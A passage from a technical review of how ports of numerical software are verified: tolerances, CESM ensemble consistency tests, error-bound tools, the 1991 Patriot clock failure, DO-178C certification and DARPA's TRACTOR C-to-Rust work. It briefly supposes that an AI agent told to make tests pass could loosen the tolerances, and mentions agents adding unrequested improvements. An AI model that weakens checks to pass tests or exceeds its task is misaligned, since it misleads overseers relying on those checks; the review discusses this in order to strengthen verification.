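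### Tolerances from perturbed runs

Nobody can derive a useful bound by hand for a whole weather model. Its developers can instead change the starting values very slightly, rerun the original, and measure how far the results move. Rosinski and Williamson proposed an early version of this test in 1997, as Zeman and Schär describe. For the first few time steps, the differences between the port and the original had to stay within one or two orders of magnitude of rounding error. For the first few days, they could grow no faster than differences caused by a tiny change in the starting state. The test stopped working for later versions of the US atmosphere model it was designed for, because tiny changes in those versions grow past the limits within a few steps.

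*Latest Developments in Probtest* (Lauber, Ghielmini and colleagues, 2026) explains that exact tests do not work for ICON because its CPU and GPU results normally differ. ICON's developers instead use a tool called probtest, which runs the CPU version several times with slightly different starting values and measures how much the differences grow for each variable. According to the *Probtest* documentation, the tool records the minimum, maximum and mean for every chosen variable, height level and time step. The largest spread among the runs determines the tolerance, and the GPU version passes if its values stay within it.

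*Run Probtest on Säntis*, a guide from the Swiss climate-modelling centre C2SM, starts with ten runs. If the GPU version fails, the user adds 39 more and recalculates the tolerance. If it still fails, the GPU result is probably wrong. Starting with ten runs saves computing time, but the extra runs can only turn a fail into a pass. They can widen the measured spread but never narrow it, and nobody repeats the test for a port that passed the first time.

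The summary values can also miss errors in position. If a wrong index shifts a whole field sideways by one grid cell, the field's minimum, maximum and mean stay the same. The test would catch the mistake only if it soon changed those values for another variable, or for the same variable at a later step.

Bianco and colleagues cover some of this gap with two other tests of their Python version of ICON's dynamical core, the part that calculates the movement of air. They first save the inputs and outputs of short sections of the Fortran, run the Python on the same inputs, and compare the outputs. They then run both versions side by side inside the full model. After each comparison, the model continues with the Fortran's values, so an early difference cannot grow and distort later comparisons. They run Probtest last, over 5 to 10 time steps.

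### Random rounding

Changing the starting values does not show which operation causes the trouble. CADNA and Verificarlo instead introduce small random errors into the arithmetic itself. CADNA, a library for C, C++ and Fortran, carries three copies of each number and randomly rounds each result up or down. Digits that match across the copies are probably reliable. CADNA can also warn when rounding could change which branch an "if" statement takes. Verificarlo is a compiler that adds the errors to floating-point operations, and the user runs the program many times to measure the spread of the results.

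In the earlier example, x·x − y·y with x and y both equal to 1 + 3·2^−28, random rounding can round each product to either of the two nearest doubles, so the difference can be 0, 2^−52 or −2^−52. Since even the sign varies, no digit of the result is reliable. A tester should therefore not reject a port for giving a different tiny number here, but should check the step that uses the number, such as a square root.

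The spread of results under random rounding gives a tolerance for the inputs tested, but no guarantee for others. Some code also depends on ordinary rounding. For example, (x + 2^52) − 2^52 normally rounds x to the nearest whole number, but with random rounding it can turn 2.1 into 3. A large spread in such code would come from the tool rather than a weakness in the program.

### Proved error bounds

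Gappa, FPTaylor and Daisy calculate bounds on rounding error that hold for every input in a given range. The user supplies a formula, the range of each variable and the number format. Gappa combines ranges and rounding rules into a proof that another program can check. FPTaylor calculates how strongly each rounding error affects the result, then searches for the worst case. Daisy offers several such methods and can also look for where lower precision would be enough.

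The error bound for x·x − y·y, with x and y between 1 and 2, can be calculated by hand. Each product is at most 4, so rounding it causes an error of at most 4u. The difference is at most 3 in size, so rounding it adds at most 3u. Ignoring much smaller terms, the total error is at most 11u. With fused multiply-add, the processor skips the rounding of one product, which lowers the bound to 7u. A port that fuses can therefore differ from an original that does not by at most 18u, or about 2 × 10^−15 in double precision.

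These tools work best on short formulas. Long loops and "if" statements make the bounds very wide or the analysis too slow, so the tools suit single kernels and not whole climate models. The bounds also hold only for the ranges the user states. A bound for temperatures between 200 and 320 K does not apply to a run in which an earlier mistake has produced 400 K.

### The thresholds that ports have used

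Published tolerances for single routines range from 10^−15 to 10^−4. The last column of the table divides each tolerance by the largest relative error of one rounding, which gives roughly the number of roundings, all in the same direction, that would use up the tolerance. A single rounding error would also use it up if cancellation magnified the error by that factor.

| Port | Relative tolerance | Roundings allowed |
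|---|---|---|
| FESOM2 to JAX, point by point | 10^−15 | 9 |
| FESOM2 to JAX, sums | 10^−12 | 9,000 |
| NICAM | 10^−13 | 900 |
| ICON, standard | 10^−12 | 9,000 |
| ICON, some routines | 10^−7 | 900 million |
| CReSS, single precision | 10^−5 | 170 |
| CLM-ml | 10^−4 | 900 billion |

FESOM2's two values make sense because a sum involves more roundings than a calculation at one point. NICAM's 10^−13 is reasonable for a routine with up to a few hundred operations in a row and no strong cancellation. CReSS's tolerance is the second loosest in the table, but it allows only 170 roundings because the model uses single precision.

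ICON's tolerance of 10^−7 needs a better justification. Bianco and colleagues attribute it to problems such as cancellation, mostly because the Fortran compiler may reorder operations. That is plausible, but they do not report how much each routine magnifies errors. They could measure this by changing the inputs by one ulp and rerunning the Fortran routine. If the output changes by only 10^−11, a tolerance of 10^−7 is far too loose.

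Ordinary rounding in double precision cannot explain a tolerance as loose as CLM-ml's 10^−4. That tolerance could be right for a routine with an iterative solver, which may stop one step earlier in the port, but not for every routine in the model. The Kessler rainfall port based its tolerance on the measured spread between builds of the original code, which is a sounder method.

A tolerance chosen after a failure is especially hard to justify, because loosening the tolerance is the easiest way to make a failing test pass. Shi searched the histories of 11 libraries of GPU routines and estimated that developers had loosened tolerances about two and a half times as often as they had tightened them. Some of those changes were surely correct. But an agent told to make all the tests pass could also loosen the tolerances if it can edit them.

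## How can a statistical test separate a port error from chaotic variation?

Rounding alone can change the simulated weather in a chaotic model, so a statistical test compares the port with an ensemble of runs of the original. The port passes if its results could plausibly belong to that ensemble. The best-documented such test is the one for the Community Earth System Model (CESM), a climate model developed mainly at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research.

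Moving CESM to a new machine used to require simulating several hundred years, usually 400, and asking a senior climate scientist to approve the results. *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (Baker, Hammerling and colleagues, 2015) replaced this with a calculation that needs only three one-year runs of the new version.

### The CESM ensemble consistency test

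The test has six steps:

1. Run the accepted version of the model 151 times for one year, each time changing the initial air temperatures by random amounts of about 10^−14.
2. Average each of 120 atmospheric variables over the year and the globe, which reduces each run to 120 numbers.
3. Standardise each number, as the NICAM team did, so that it counts standard deviations from the ensemble mean.
4. Convert the 120 numbers into principal components and keep the first 50.
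5. Run the new version three times and calculate the same 50 components, using the means, standard deviations and weights from the ensemble.
6. Mark every component that lies more than two standard deviations from the ensemble mean. The new version fails if at least three components are outside this limit in at least two of the three runs.

Principal component analysis replaces the original variables with weighted sums of them. The first sum varies the most across the ensemble, and each later one varies as much as possible while remaining uncorrelated with those before it. CESM needs this step because many of its variables rise and fall together. A single disturbance could therefore push dozens of them out of range at once, which would make it hard to decide how many failures are too many.

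The components also reveal unusual combinations of values. Suppose standardised rainfall and cloud cover have a correlation of 0.9. Their two components are (rain + cloud)/√2, with a standard deviation of 1.38, and (rain − cloud)/√2, with a standard deviation of 0.32. If a new run has rainfall one standard deviation above average and cloud cover one below, neither value is unusual by itself, but the second component is 1.41. That is about 4.5 times its standard deviation, because rain and cloud almost never move so far in opposite directions in the ensemble.

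The following invented scores, in standard deviations, show how the counting works. All other components are within the limit.

| Component | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Outside in at least two runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 11 | −2.6 | −0.3 | −2.2 | Yes |
| 28 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 | No |
| 40 | 1.8 | −1.9 | 1.7 | No |

Only two components count, so this version passes. If component 28 had scored 2.2 in the second run instead of 1.2, three would count and the version would fail.

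Baker and colleagues chose these limits by simulation, so that a correct version would fail about 0.5% of the time. A formula in *The ensemble consistency test* (Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar figure. If the scores follow a normal distribution, each score has a probability r = 0.0455 of falling outside its limit. The probability that the same component falls outside in at least two of three runs is 3r²(1 − r) + r³, or about 0.006. With 50 independent components, the chance that three or more fail this way is about 0.35%.

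### What the test caught and passed

Baker and colleagues tried the test on changes that should be harmless, on deliberate changes to the model's physics, and on changes whose effect they could not predict:

| Change | Result | Components that counted |
|---|---|---|
| Two other compilers, a newer Intel compiler, no optimisation, no threading | All five passed | 0 to 2 |
| Eleven altered physical parameters | Ten failed | 9 to 45 |
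| | One passed | 1 |
| Nine other machine and compiler combinations | Six passed | 0 or 1 |
| | Three failed | 4 or 5 |
| Aggressive optimisation, Intel versions 13 and 14 | Both passed | 1 |
| Aggressive optimisation, Intel version 15 | Failed | 38 |

Most of the parameter changes were large, but reducing a dust-emission factor from 0.55 to 0.45 was enough to cause a failure. The one change that passed altered horizontal diffusion, which smooths out small features. Diffusion mainly affects extremes such as heavy rain, which a global annual average hides.

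The three machine failures were close to the limit. When the team repeated the test seven times on two of the machines, Mira and Blue Waters, some sets of runs passed and others failed. A port with a similar result would need more runs before anyone could accept or reject it.

The test also found real mistakes. When CESM's developers installed a new version of the sea-ice code that was not supposed to change the climate, the test failed with all three compilers, with 19 or 20 components outside the limit. They then found several errors that the sea-ice code's own tests had missed, and some settings that needed adjusting. An early form of the test failed only on Mira, which stores the bytes of each number in the opposite order from the other machines. The failure revealed an error in the code that generates random clouds. The error appeared only with that byte order.

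### Why nine time steps can be enough

*Nine time steps* describes a faster version of the test, which uses the model's state after nine half-hour steps, or 4.5 simulated hours. It averages each variable over the globe but not over time. The ensemble has 350 runs and 108 variables, and each run takes about one seventieth as much computing as a one-year run.

The new test tolerates the fast growth of tiny differences because it compares them with the spread of the ensemble, which grows just as quickly. That growth had made Rosinski and Williamson's test fail, so many people had thought such a short test impossible. By the ninth step, the temperature changes have affected almost every variable, but the global averages still vary little between runs, so a real change can be detected before the model's feedbacks obscure it.

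The two versions agreed on nearly every change the researchers tried. To study the exceptions, they ran each altered model 30 times and applied the test to all 4,060 possible groups of three runs. The table shows how often each test failed.

| Change | One-year test | Nine-step test |
|---|---|---|
| Different random number generator | 4.7% | 99.4% |
| Different time-stepping method for air motion | 2.5% | 100% |
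| Less frequent transport of trace substances | 1.8% | 100% |
| Altered horizontal diffusion | 33.0% | 100% |
| Bare glacier ice that reflects no sunlight | 12.8% | 96.3% |
| No reflection of sunlight north of 57°N | 41.6% | 0.1% |
| Drainage from deep soil 10,000 times faster | 30.7% | 0.1% |

The first three changes affect small or short-lived features and should not alter the long-term climate, so failing the nine-step test could mislead a developer. The glacier error affected only 0.36% of grid cells, but it shifted the global averages of absorbed sunlight by more than they normally vary at that stage.

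The researchers designed the last two changes to escape the fast test. The runs begin on 1 January, when the far north is almost dark, so the reflection of sunlight there has little effect. Water draining from deep soil takes months to affect the air. Even the one-year test missed each change more often than it caught it.

*Nine time steps* recommends running the fast test first and the one-year test only if the fast one fails, because no change suggested by climate scientists and engineers passed the fast test but failed the longer one. That is reasonable for a new compiler or a small edit. But an AI port can contain a mistake anywhere in the model, including a slow-acting one like the freshwater leak in FESOM2-JAX. A port that passes the fast test should therefore also undergo a longer one.

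### The 2025 version

CESM has grown since 2015, and Price-Broncucia and colleagues recalculated the settings for version 2.3, which has 275 usable variables. They recommend 130 components, a limit of 2.24 standard deviations, seven time steps and an ensemble of 1,800 runs. With 130 components and the old limit of two standard deviations, a correct version would fail about 4% of the time.

The ensemble has to be large because a small one underestimates how much the minor components vary. This makes the limits for those components too narrow and causes false alarms. Smaller models need fewer runs. For the atmosphere model MPAS-A, which has 43 usable variables, 200 runs and 26 components were enough.

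One MPAS-A experiment introduced a bug closely resembling a translation error. The original code sets minimum viscosities in the top three layers of air at one third, two thirds and all of a constant. The team rewrote this as a general loop, once correctly and once with an off-by-one index that made the fractions zero, one third and two thirds. After six simulated hours, the typical wind difference from the original was 0.12430 for the correct version and 0.12436 for the faulty one, too close for a developer to tell them apart. The ensemble test failed the correct version in 0.22% of trials and the faulty one in 100%.

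The test works poorly for ports that switch from double to single precision. Single precision rounds away the tiny initial temperature changes, so the new runs are identical. Price-Broncucia and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem.

### Tests that keep more detail

Zeman and Schär compare two ensembles in every grid cell, using hourly or instantaneous values, because regional errors can cancel in a global average. They tested the method on the regional model COSMO with a tiny amount of added diffusion, a switch to single precision and a major update of the supercomputer's system. Averaging over space made the test less sensitive to small-scale changes such as diffusion. Many changes were detectable only in the first few hours, before chaos had spread the ensembles too widely.

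When thousands of cells are tested at the 5% significance level, about 5% of them will differ by chance. If the cells were independent, at least 10 out of 100, or 537 out of 10,000, would have to differ for the whole map to count as different. Neighbouring cells have similar weather, so these figures are too low for real maps. One solution is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the cells that the test flags. The method sorts the cells by p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance) and sets a stricter limit when few cells have low p-values. With 10,000 cells and a 5% rate, a single cell is flagged only if its p-value is below 0.000005, but 100 cells are flagged if each has a p-value below 0.0005.

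CESM's ocean test also compares individual grid points, because global averages had hidden the effects of known changes to the ocean model. It requires at least 90% of points to pass. According to ESMCI's *CESM-ECT (CESM Ensemble Consistency Test)*, the test compares one new 12-month run with a 40-run ensemble. A team porting an ocean model such as FESOM2 would do better to start from this version than from the atmospheric one.

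*HECT* (Dalmasso, Vincent and colleagues, 2020) proposed training a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, to tell accepted runs from new ones. For each run X, the classifier estimates the probability r(X) that the run came from the new version. If π is the share of new runs in the data, the test statistic is the average of (r(X) − π)². A classifier that has learned nothing gives every run the probability π, so the statistic is zero. The test would compare the statistic with values from groups of accepted runs.

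A classifier could use whole maps or sequences of time steps to find local differences that averaging removes, and show where they are. But Dalmasso and colleagues described only planned experiments, and a classifier may be hard to train on three new runs with about 1.7 billion values each.

E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate model, has a set of tests meant to reduce the need for expert review. The E3SM paper *Moving Beyond Bit-for-bit* describes some that compare ensembles of roughly one-year runs. Zeman and Schär's review describes one that applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, also used for EC-Earth3, to global annual averages. Another compares yearly extremes of temperature and rainfall at each grid point, but it was much less sensitive to changes in compiler optimisation. Two tests that combine many variables generally needed more runs than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to detect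 the same change.

E3SM can also use Wan and colleagues' time-step convergence test. As a model's time step shrinks, its results should approach a reference solution calculated with a very short step. If a port solves different equations, its results will stop approaching the original's reference solution. The test needs only short runs, but it cannot detect a mistake in a quantity that the model calculates only for output, such as a heat index.

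### Tracing a failure to its source

An ensemble test shows that two versions differ but not where the difference began. Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases*, developed a way to narrow the search in CESM's 1.5 million lines:

1. Find the few output variables that differ most from the ensemble.
2. Discard code that the chosen configuration does not compile or has not yet run. This left about 660,000 lines.
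3. Turn the remaining code into a network with a link from one variable to another wherever the first helps to calculate the second.
4. Trace the links backwards from the affected outputs, and divide the resulting network into clusters.
5. In each cluster, compare the values of the best-connected variables in a normal run and a failing one. Keep the parts of the network that lead to variables that differ, discard the parts that lead only to variables that agree, and repeat.

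When a planted error changed a number from 0.20 to 2.00 and affected a single output, the method reduced the search to 14 variables. It was less successful with an error that changed a coefficient in a widely used formula for water vapour from 0.0081328 to 0.0081828. The first round left 4,243 variables, and the method could not narrow the search much further because the variables were so closely connected. The team only simulated the comparisons in the fifth step, using its knowledge of where the errors were.

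The work grew out of the failures on Mira. Several months of investigation by many experts had traced them to fused multiply-add (FMA) in the code for cloud physics. Milroy and colleagues' method pointed to the same code in its first round. They then switched off AVX2, a set of processor instructions that in their builds included FMA, in selected modules:

| Where AVX2 was off | Failure rate |
|---|---|
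| Nowhere | 92% |
| 50 largest modules | 86% |
| 50 random modules, average of ten selections | 83% |
| 50 best-connected modules | 8% |
| Everywhere | 2% |

The best-connected modules thus accounted for most of the failures, and developers could keep the faster instructions in more than 500 others. FMA had a similar effect in MPAS-A, where 88% of trials on a new machine failed with FMA and 0.1% failed without it. Price-Broncucia and colleagues do not know exactly how FMA changes the results, but a correct port may fail only because its compiler uses FMA and the original's does not. The team should first test the port with FMA switched off in both versions, then test FMA separately.

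The network method works on Fortran code, and Milroy and colleagues left C and C++ for later work. More directly, a port team can look for the first point where the two versions' saved values differ, as the ForTress and FESOM2 teams did. The list of most affected outputs would still help the team decide where to start.

### What a pass proves

A version passes these tests when they fail to find a difference, which can happen because there is none or because the test is too weak. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. For the original CESM rule, suppose a port error shifts ten of the 50 components by the same amount, and the scores are independent and normally distributed:

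| Shift in each of the ten components | Chance that the port fails |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 6% |
| Two standard deviations | 95% |
| Three standard deviations | Almost 100% |

The test will almost certainly catch the largest of these errors, but the smallest would pass 94% of the time. The rule also requires three components to fail, so an error confined to one would pass about 96% of the time, whatever its size. Few real errors affect only one component, because each component combines all the variables. For example, the change from 0.20 to 2.00 affected one output and still failed the nine-step test.

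More runs make small errors much easier to find. With 30 runs of the port and 151 of the original, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.2 standard deviations. A shift of one standard deviation would be about five times the standard error, so comparing the averages directly would reveal it.

An equivalence test requires positive evidence that the two versions agree. The team first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter to the model's users. It then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two versions' averages, and accepts the port only if the whole interval lies within the margin. If the true difference is as large as the margin, the port has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

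Suppose the margin is one standard deviation and the original has 151 runs. With three runs of the port, the interval extends 0.96 standard deviations on either side of the measured difference, so even a perfect port would have only about a 5% chance of passing. With 15 runs, the interval extends 0.45 standard deviations and the chance rises to 96%. A team therefore can't improve its chances of passing an equivalence test by doing fewer runs, as it could with an ordinary test.

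Zeman and Schär consider a change insignificant if their test does not detect it, and the CESM test and HECT follow similar logic. An equivalence test, which checks whether the difference between two versions is smaller than a set margin, would be a useful addition for the quantities that scientists use most. The NICAM team's 100 runs of each version would be enough for a margin of half a standard deviation. The margin has to be based on the model's intended use, because a difference of one standard deviation of natural variation may be harmless in a weather forecast but too large in a study of slow warming.

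### Rare, regional and slow faults

A statistical test can't find an error in code that does not run. In the CESM configuration that Milroy and colleagues examined, about 60% of the compiled subprograms had not run by the second time step. Some would run later and others never would. An ensemble helps little, because all its runs start on the same date with almost the same weather. A mistake in the treatment of a rare type of storm could affect none of the 1,800 runs. Tests of individual routines can supply rare conditions directly, and runs started in different seasons would execute more of the code.

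Regional faults are easiest to detect early in a run. An error of 1 K over 0.36% of the globe changes the global average by only 0.0036 K. That change may be obvious after nine time steps, but varying weather may hide it after a year. Comparing individual grid cells helps if the fault stays in one place.

Detecting slow faults requires longer runs, which many short runs cannot fully replace. E3SM's *Exploring an Ensemble-Based Approach to Atmospheric Climate Modeling and Testing at Scale* found that the climate of many short simulations differed detectably from that of one long simulation, largely because of slow variations. Checking whether the model's budget balances is often a more sensitive test for a water or energy leak than comparing climates, because the budget should balance in every run regardless of the simulated weather.

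### When the accepted ensemble is wrong

All these tests assume the original code is correct, so a bug in it can make their results wrong, just as it can distort a tolerance based on the original's variation. If CESM's developers had built their accepted ensemble on Mira while the random-cloud error was present, machines that ran the code correctly would have failed the test.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be certain an accepted ensemble is right. Later work on CESM recommended combining equal numbers of runs from three compilers, so that the ensemble includes ordinary differences between compilers. This reduces false alarms, but if one compiler exposes a bug, its faulty runs become part of the accepted range. Developers should therefore compare the three groups before combining them, as the EC-Earth3 team compared runs from its two machines.

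## What do safety standards require of rewritten code?

Code is safety-critical if a fault could contribute to someone's death or injury, as in programs that move an aircraft's control surfaces, apply a car's brakes or set the dose from an infusion pump. Two correct versions of a climate model can give different weather on the same day, so scientists compare their averages. A brake controller has to give an acceptable command every time, often within milliseconds, so a rewrite that is right on average can still cause a crash. Control computers also tend to use less precision than scientific ones. Many use fixed-point arithmetic, in which integers represent fractions, and a single rounding error can be far larger than in double precision.

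### The Patriot failure of 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery protecting the area did not engage it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer converted time.

After the radar detected a missile, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of detection to predict where it would appear next. The computer then searched only a small region around that point, called the range gate. The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which the program had to convert to seconds. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits.

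GAO does not give the error per tick, but its figures match a value of 0.1 cut off after 23 binary places. Multiplying 0.1 by 2^23 gives 838,860.8. Dropping the fraction leaves 838,860, so each tick is too short by 0.8/2^23, or about 9.54 × 10^−8, seconds. Over the 3.6 million ticks in 100 hours, the error adds up to 0.3433 seconds.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
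|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

GAO's distances imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere the report gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,680 metres per second, which would make the last shift about 575 metres. Either shift is far too large for the Patriot to track its target. It lost the target once the gate had shifted by half its own size, after about 20 hours, and this battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

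A slightly slow clock should hardly matter if the program converts both radar times the same way, because the error over a one-second gap is only about a microsecond. Robert Skeel, a numerical analyst, explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that an earlier update had introduced a more accurate conversion, but the programmers had not inserted it everywhere it was needed. The program therefore subtracted a time with the error from a time without it, so the errors did not cancel.

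People wrote and updated all of this code, but an AI port could go wrong in the same way if it improved the precision of some routines and not others. The error also depended on the rounding rule. Rounding 838,860.8 to the nearest whole number, 838,861, would have made the error a quarter as large, and the gate would have reached its limit after about 80 hours instead of 20.

A short test would not have revealed the problem, because the gate moved only 7 metres in the first hour. The Patriot's designers had expected it to run for a few hours at each site. On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. It released corrected software five days later, but the software did not reach Dhahran until the day after the attack. On 21 February the Army warned users about "very long run times" without specifying a length. Restarting the system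 took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock.

### Changing approved aircraft software

DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, sets objectives for planning, writing and testing software used on aircraft. The European aviation regulator, EASA, accepts it in *AMC 20-115D* (2017) as one way to show that software meets the rules. The FAA's *AC 20-115D*, the American counterpart, has almost the same technical content. The number of objectives depends on the worst effect a fault could have. Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, has to meet the most, and Level E software has to meet none.

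A supplier that reuses approved software unchanged can often rely on the original approval. If the supplier changes the software, EASA expects a change impact analysis, which sets out what changed, what the change could affect and which checks the supplier has to repeat. The analysis covers the code, the tools, the development environment and the processor. Translating a program into another language changes several of these, so the supplier would probably have to repeat most of the verification.

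The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, describes what DO-178C requires for smaller changes. A developer who changes the settings of a code generator must analyse the effect, because the generated code may change. If the processor changes, the developer can expect to repeat at least a minimum set of the tests that run the software on its hardware.

Under DO-178C, the new program must meet its requirements but does not have to give the same numbers as the old one. Suppose a requirement allows an error of 10 feet in a calculated altitude. A port that differs from the original by 6 feet could pass even if the difference came from a mistyped constant. Holloway and Graydon (2018) set out the reasoning behind DO-178C in *Explicate ’78*, written for the FAA. One of their main observations is that the standard relies heavily on the system requirements.

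DO-178C requires reviewers to check the source code's "accuracy and consistency", an objective listed in AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*. According to AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*, this check covers stack use, worst-case timing and the absence of runtime errors. The standard's own list also includes floating-point arithmetic and the resolution of fixed-point arithmetic. EASA recommends that designers plan for overflow, division by zero and timers that run past their limit. But DO-178C sets no numerical tolerance, so each project has to write one into its requirements.

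DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, covers formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about software. Proved error bounds and verified compilers could supply some of the evidence for a port. But the proof has to model the arithmetic the aircraft's computer performs, and ForTress's proofs do not.

### When a translation tool needs qualification

DO-330, the companion document on tools, explains how to qualify a tool, which means producing evidence that it works reliably. According to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, a tool needs qualification if it automates or replaces a manual process and nobody reviews its output.

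A tool that writes code for Level A software has to meet TQL-1, the strictest of five qualification levels, while one for Level D software has to meet TQL-4. Tools that only check software need TQL-4 or TQL-5. Rapita Systems explains that testing for the strictest levels is nearly as rigorous as for Level A software itself.

An AI agent would be hard to qualify as a translator because its output can vary between runs and its provider may replace the underlying model. EASA expects a new impact analysis whenever a qualified tool or its operating environment changes. ForTress might be easier to qualify because its stored rules always translate the same source the same way.

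A developer can avoid qualifying the agent by checking all the code it produces. If the agent also runs the tests and decides whether the results are acceptable, someone has to review those decisions or qualify the agent as a verification tool.

### Why full coverage can miss a changed rounding rule

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists what each level requires:

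| Level | Required coverage |
|---|---|
| C | Every statement runs at least once |
| B | Every decision also comes out both true and false |
| A | Each condition is also shown to affect its decision by itself |

The Level A requirement is called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose a program rounds a pressure to a whole number of bars and opens a valve if the valve is enabled and the rounded pressure is at least 3. The original rounds halves away from zero. The port rounds them to the nearest even number. Three tests are enough for full MC/DC:

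| Test | Valve enabled? | Pressure (bar) | Rounded pressure in both versions | Result in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 3.2 | 3 | Opens |
| 2 | No | 3.2 | 3 | Stays shut |
| 3 | Yes | 1.8 | 2 | Stays shut |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the valve is enabled, and tests 1 and 3 only in the pressure, so each condition changes the result by itself. The tests also run every statement and produce both outcomes. The two versions agree on every test. But at 2.5 bar, the original rounds to 3 and opens the valve, while the port rounds to 2 and leaves it shut. If the sensor reports pressure in half-bar steps, that reading could be common.

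The purpose of coverage, according to the passage of DO-178C quoted in LDRA's *Object Code Verification Technical Briefing v2.0*, is to find code that the requirements-based tests did not exercise, so it is not meant to catch the port's mistake. Rapita Systems points out that correctness depends on the results of those tests. DO-178C also calls for tests at boundary values. If the requirement is that the valve opens at 2.5 bar, a test at 2.5 bar exposes the mistake. If the requirement is only to round to the nearest bar, both versions comply, and only a comparison with the original would show the difference.

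At Level A, developers must also verify any machine code they cannot trace directly to the source. This can reveal code the compiler has added, but a fused multiply-add only merges two operations already in the source. The tests could run every machine instruction without showing that the rounding had changed.

Other parts of the coverage analysis are better suited to catching the mistakes that agents have made. Developers have to exercise the data and control links between components, where NICAM's missing surface temperature and several of FESOM2's errors arose. They also have to account for extraneous code, which they cannot trace to any requirement and which could include an agent's unrequested improvement.

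### Cars, medical devices and nuclear analysis

Other industries' standards also rely on written requirements and repeated checks after a change:

| Standard | Numerical accuracy | Changed code | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, industrial control systems | Depends mainly on the project's requirements | Impact analysis and repeated verification | Strictest rules for tools whose output enters the final program |
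| ISO 26262, cars | Depends mainly on the project's requirements | Impact analysis and repeated verification | Rules depend on whether a tool's error could cause harm and go unnoticed |
| IEC 62304, medical devices | Depends mainly on the project's requirements | Analysis of the change and repeated tests | Little detail, though other quality rules require validation |
| US rules for nuclear safety analysis | Compared with the analysis's margin of error | New results compared with the old ones | Evaluation before use |

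When developers generate code from a model of a controller, ISO 26262 recommends running the model and the code on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. A team could do the same with an old program and its translation, but it would still have to decide how large a difference to accept.

The nuclear rules come closest to requiring agreement with the earlier version. If a US plant operator changes part of an approved method of safety analysis, it needs the regulator's permission unless the new results are "conservative or essentially the same". Under the industry's guidance, NEI 96-07, results are essentially the same if they differ by no more than the margin of error for that type of analysis. Its example is a move to another kind of computer that changed the results by less than 1%. That margin may be reasonable for a new computer running the same program, but a coefficient mistranslated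 in a rewrite could also change the results by less than 1%.

### What TRACTOR accepts as evidence

DARPA's *TRACTOR* is a US defence research programme to translate old C code into Rust automatically, with the quality expected of a skilled Rust programmer. Its purpose is security, because Rust rules out many of the memory errors that attackers exploit in C programs. The programme's manager attributes roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems to such errors (Wallach, 2026, *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*). Six teams began work in June 2025.

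Wallach thinks it is harder to produce evidence that two programs are equivalent than to translate the code. Old programs often lack good tests, and if the code is the only specification, someone has to decide what equivalent means. TRACTOR eventually has to persuade a team to abandon its C code, which Wallach calls "a high bar".

The programme's benchmark evaluates translations with tests that the translator cannot see. *Agentic C to Rust translation* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) describes ACTOR, a system in which an AI agent first translates the program, with instructions to produce byte-identical output and reproduce any bugs. The agent then tests the translation against the original C and repairs the differences it finds.

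ACTOR passed 325 of 338 cases, compared with 230 when it skipped the second task. Most of the gain came from SPHINCS+, a digital signature program with 128 configurations, which all passed with the comparison, up from 36 without it. Schesch and Ernst think the need for identical bits helped the agent, because even a simple test fails if the algorithm is wrong. The programme's evaluators also chose a larger program, libgit2, for all six teams to translate, and only ACTOR's version was close to correct.

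On a second benchmark, ACTOR's results depended heavily on where the expected results came from. It passed 56 of 87 projects when it wrote its own tests and 82 when it could use the benchmark's tests. Schesch and Ernst examined the 26 projects that passed only with the benchmark's tests and found that in 21 of them, the tests expected something the C code did not specify. The other five contained real translation errors.

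One of the 21 was a mathematics library. The C version met the numerical tolerance only because it kept its running totals in the 80-bit format of older x86 processors. The Rust version had to use 64-bit numbers, so a faithful translation missed the tolerance, as the C version would have at that precision. A team certifying such a port would have to decide whether the extra precision was part of the requirement or a side effect of the old processor's number format.

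Other TRACTOR teams are trying to produce stronger evidence. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a tool for proving that the Rust program behaves like the C original, and Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes one for testing equivalence at scale. Both approaches need a precisely defined reference. A proof about C code compiled without fused multiply-add would not cover a reference program compiled with it.

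Passing TRACTOR's tests would not be enough to certify a program for an aircraft, because the developer would still need requirements, reviews and coverage. According to Wallach, several companies sell Rust compilers qualified under ISO 26262 and plan to qualify them for aviation, rail and space. Such a compiler can give confidence that the machine code matches the Rust source, but it can't show that the Rust matches the original C.

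### Does it matter who wrote the code?

The FAA and EASA are also adapting existing standards to cover AI on board aircraft, with an emphasis on model validation, transparency and continuous monitoring, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. That work concerns machine-learning models whose behaviour is hard to explain, whereas a port written by an agent is ordinary source code that engineers can read and test, and that does not change after they compile it.

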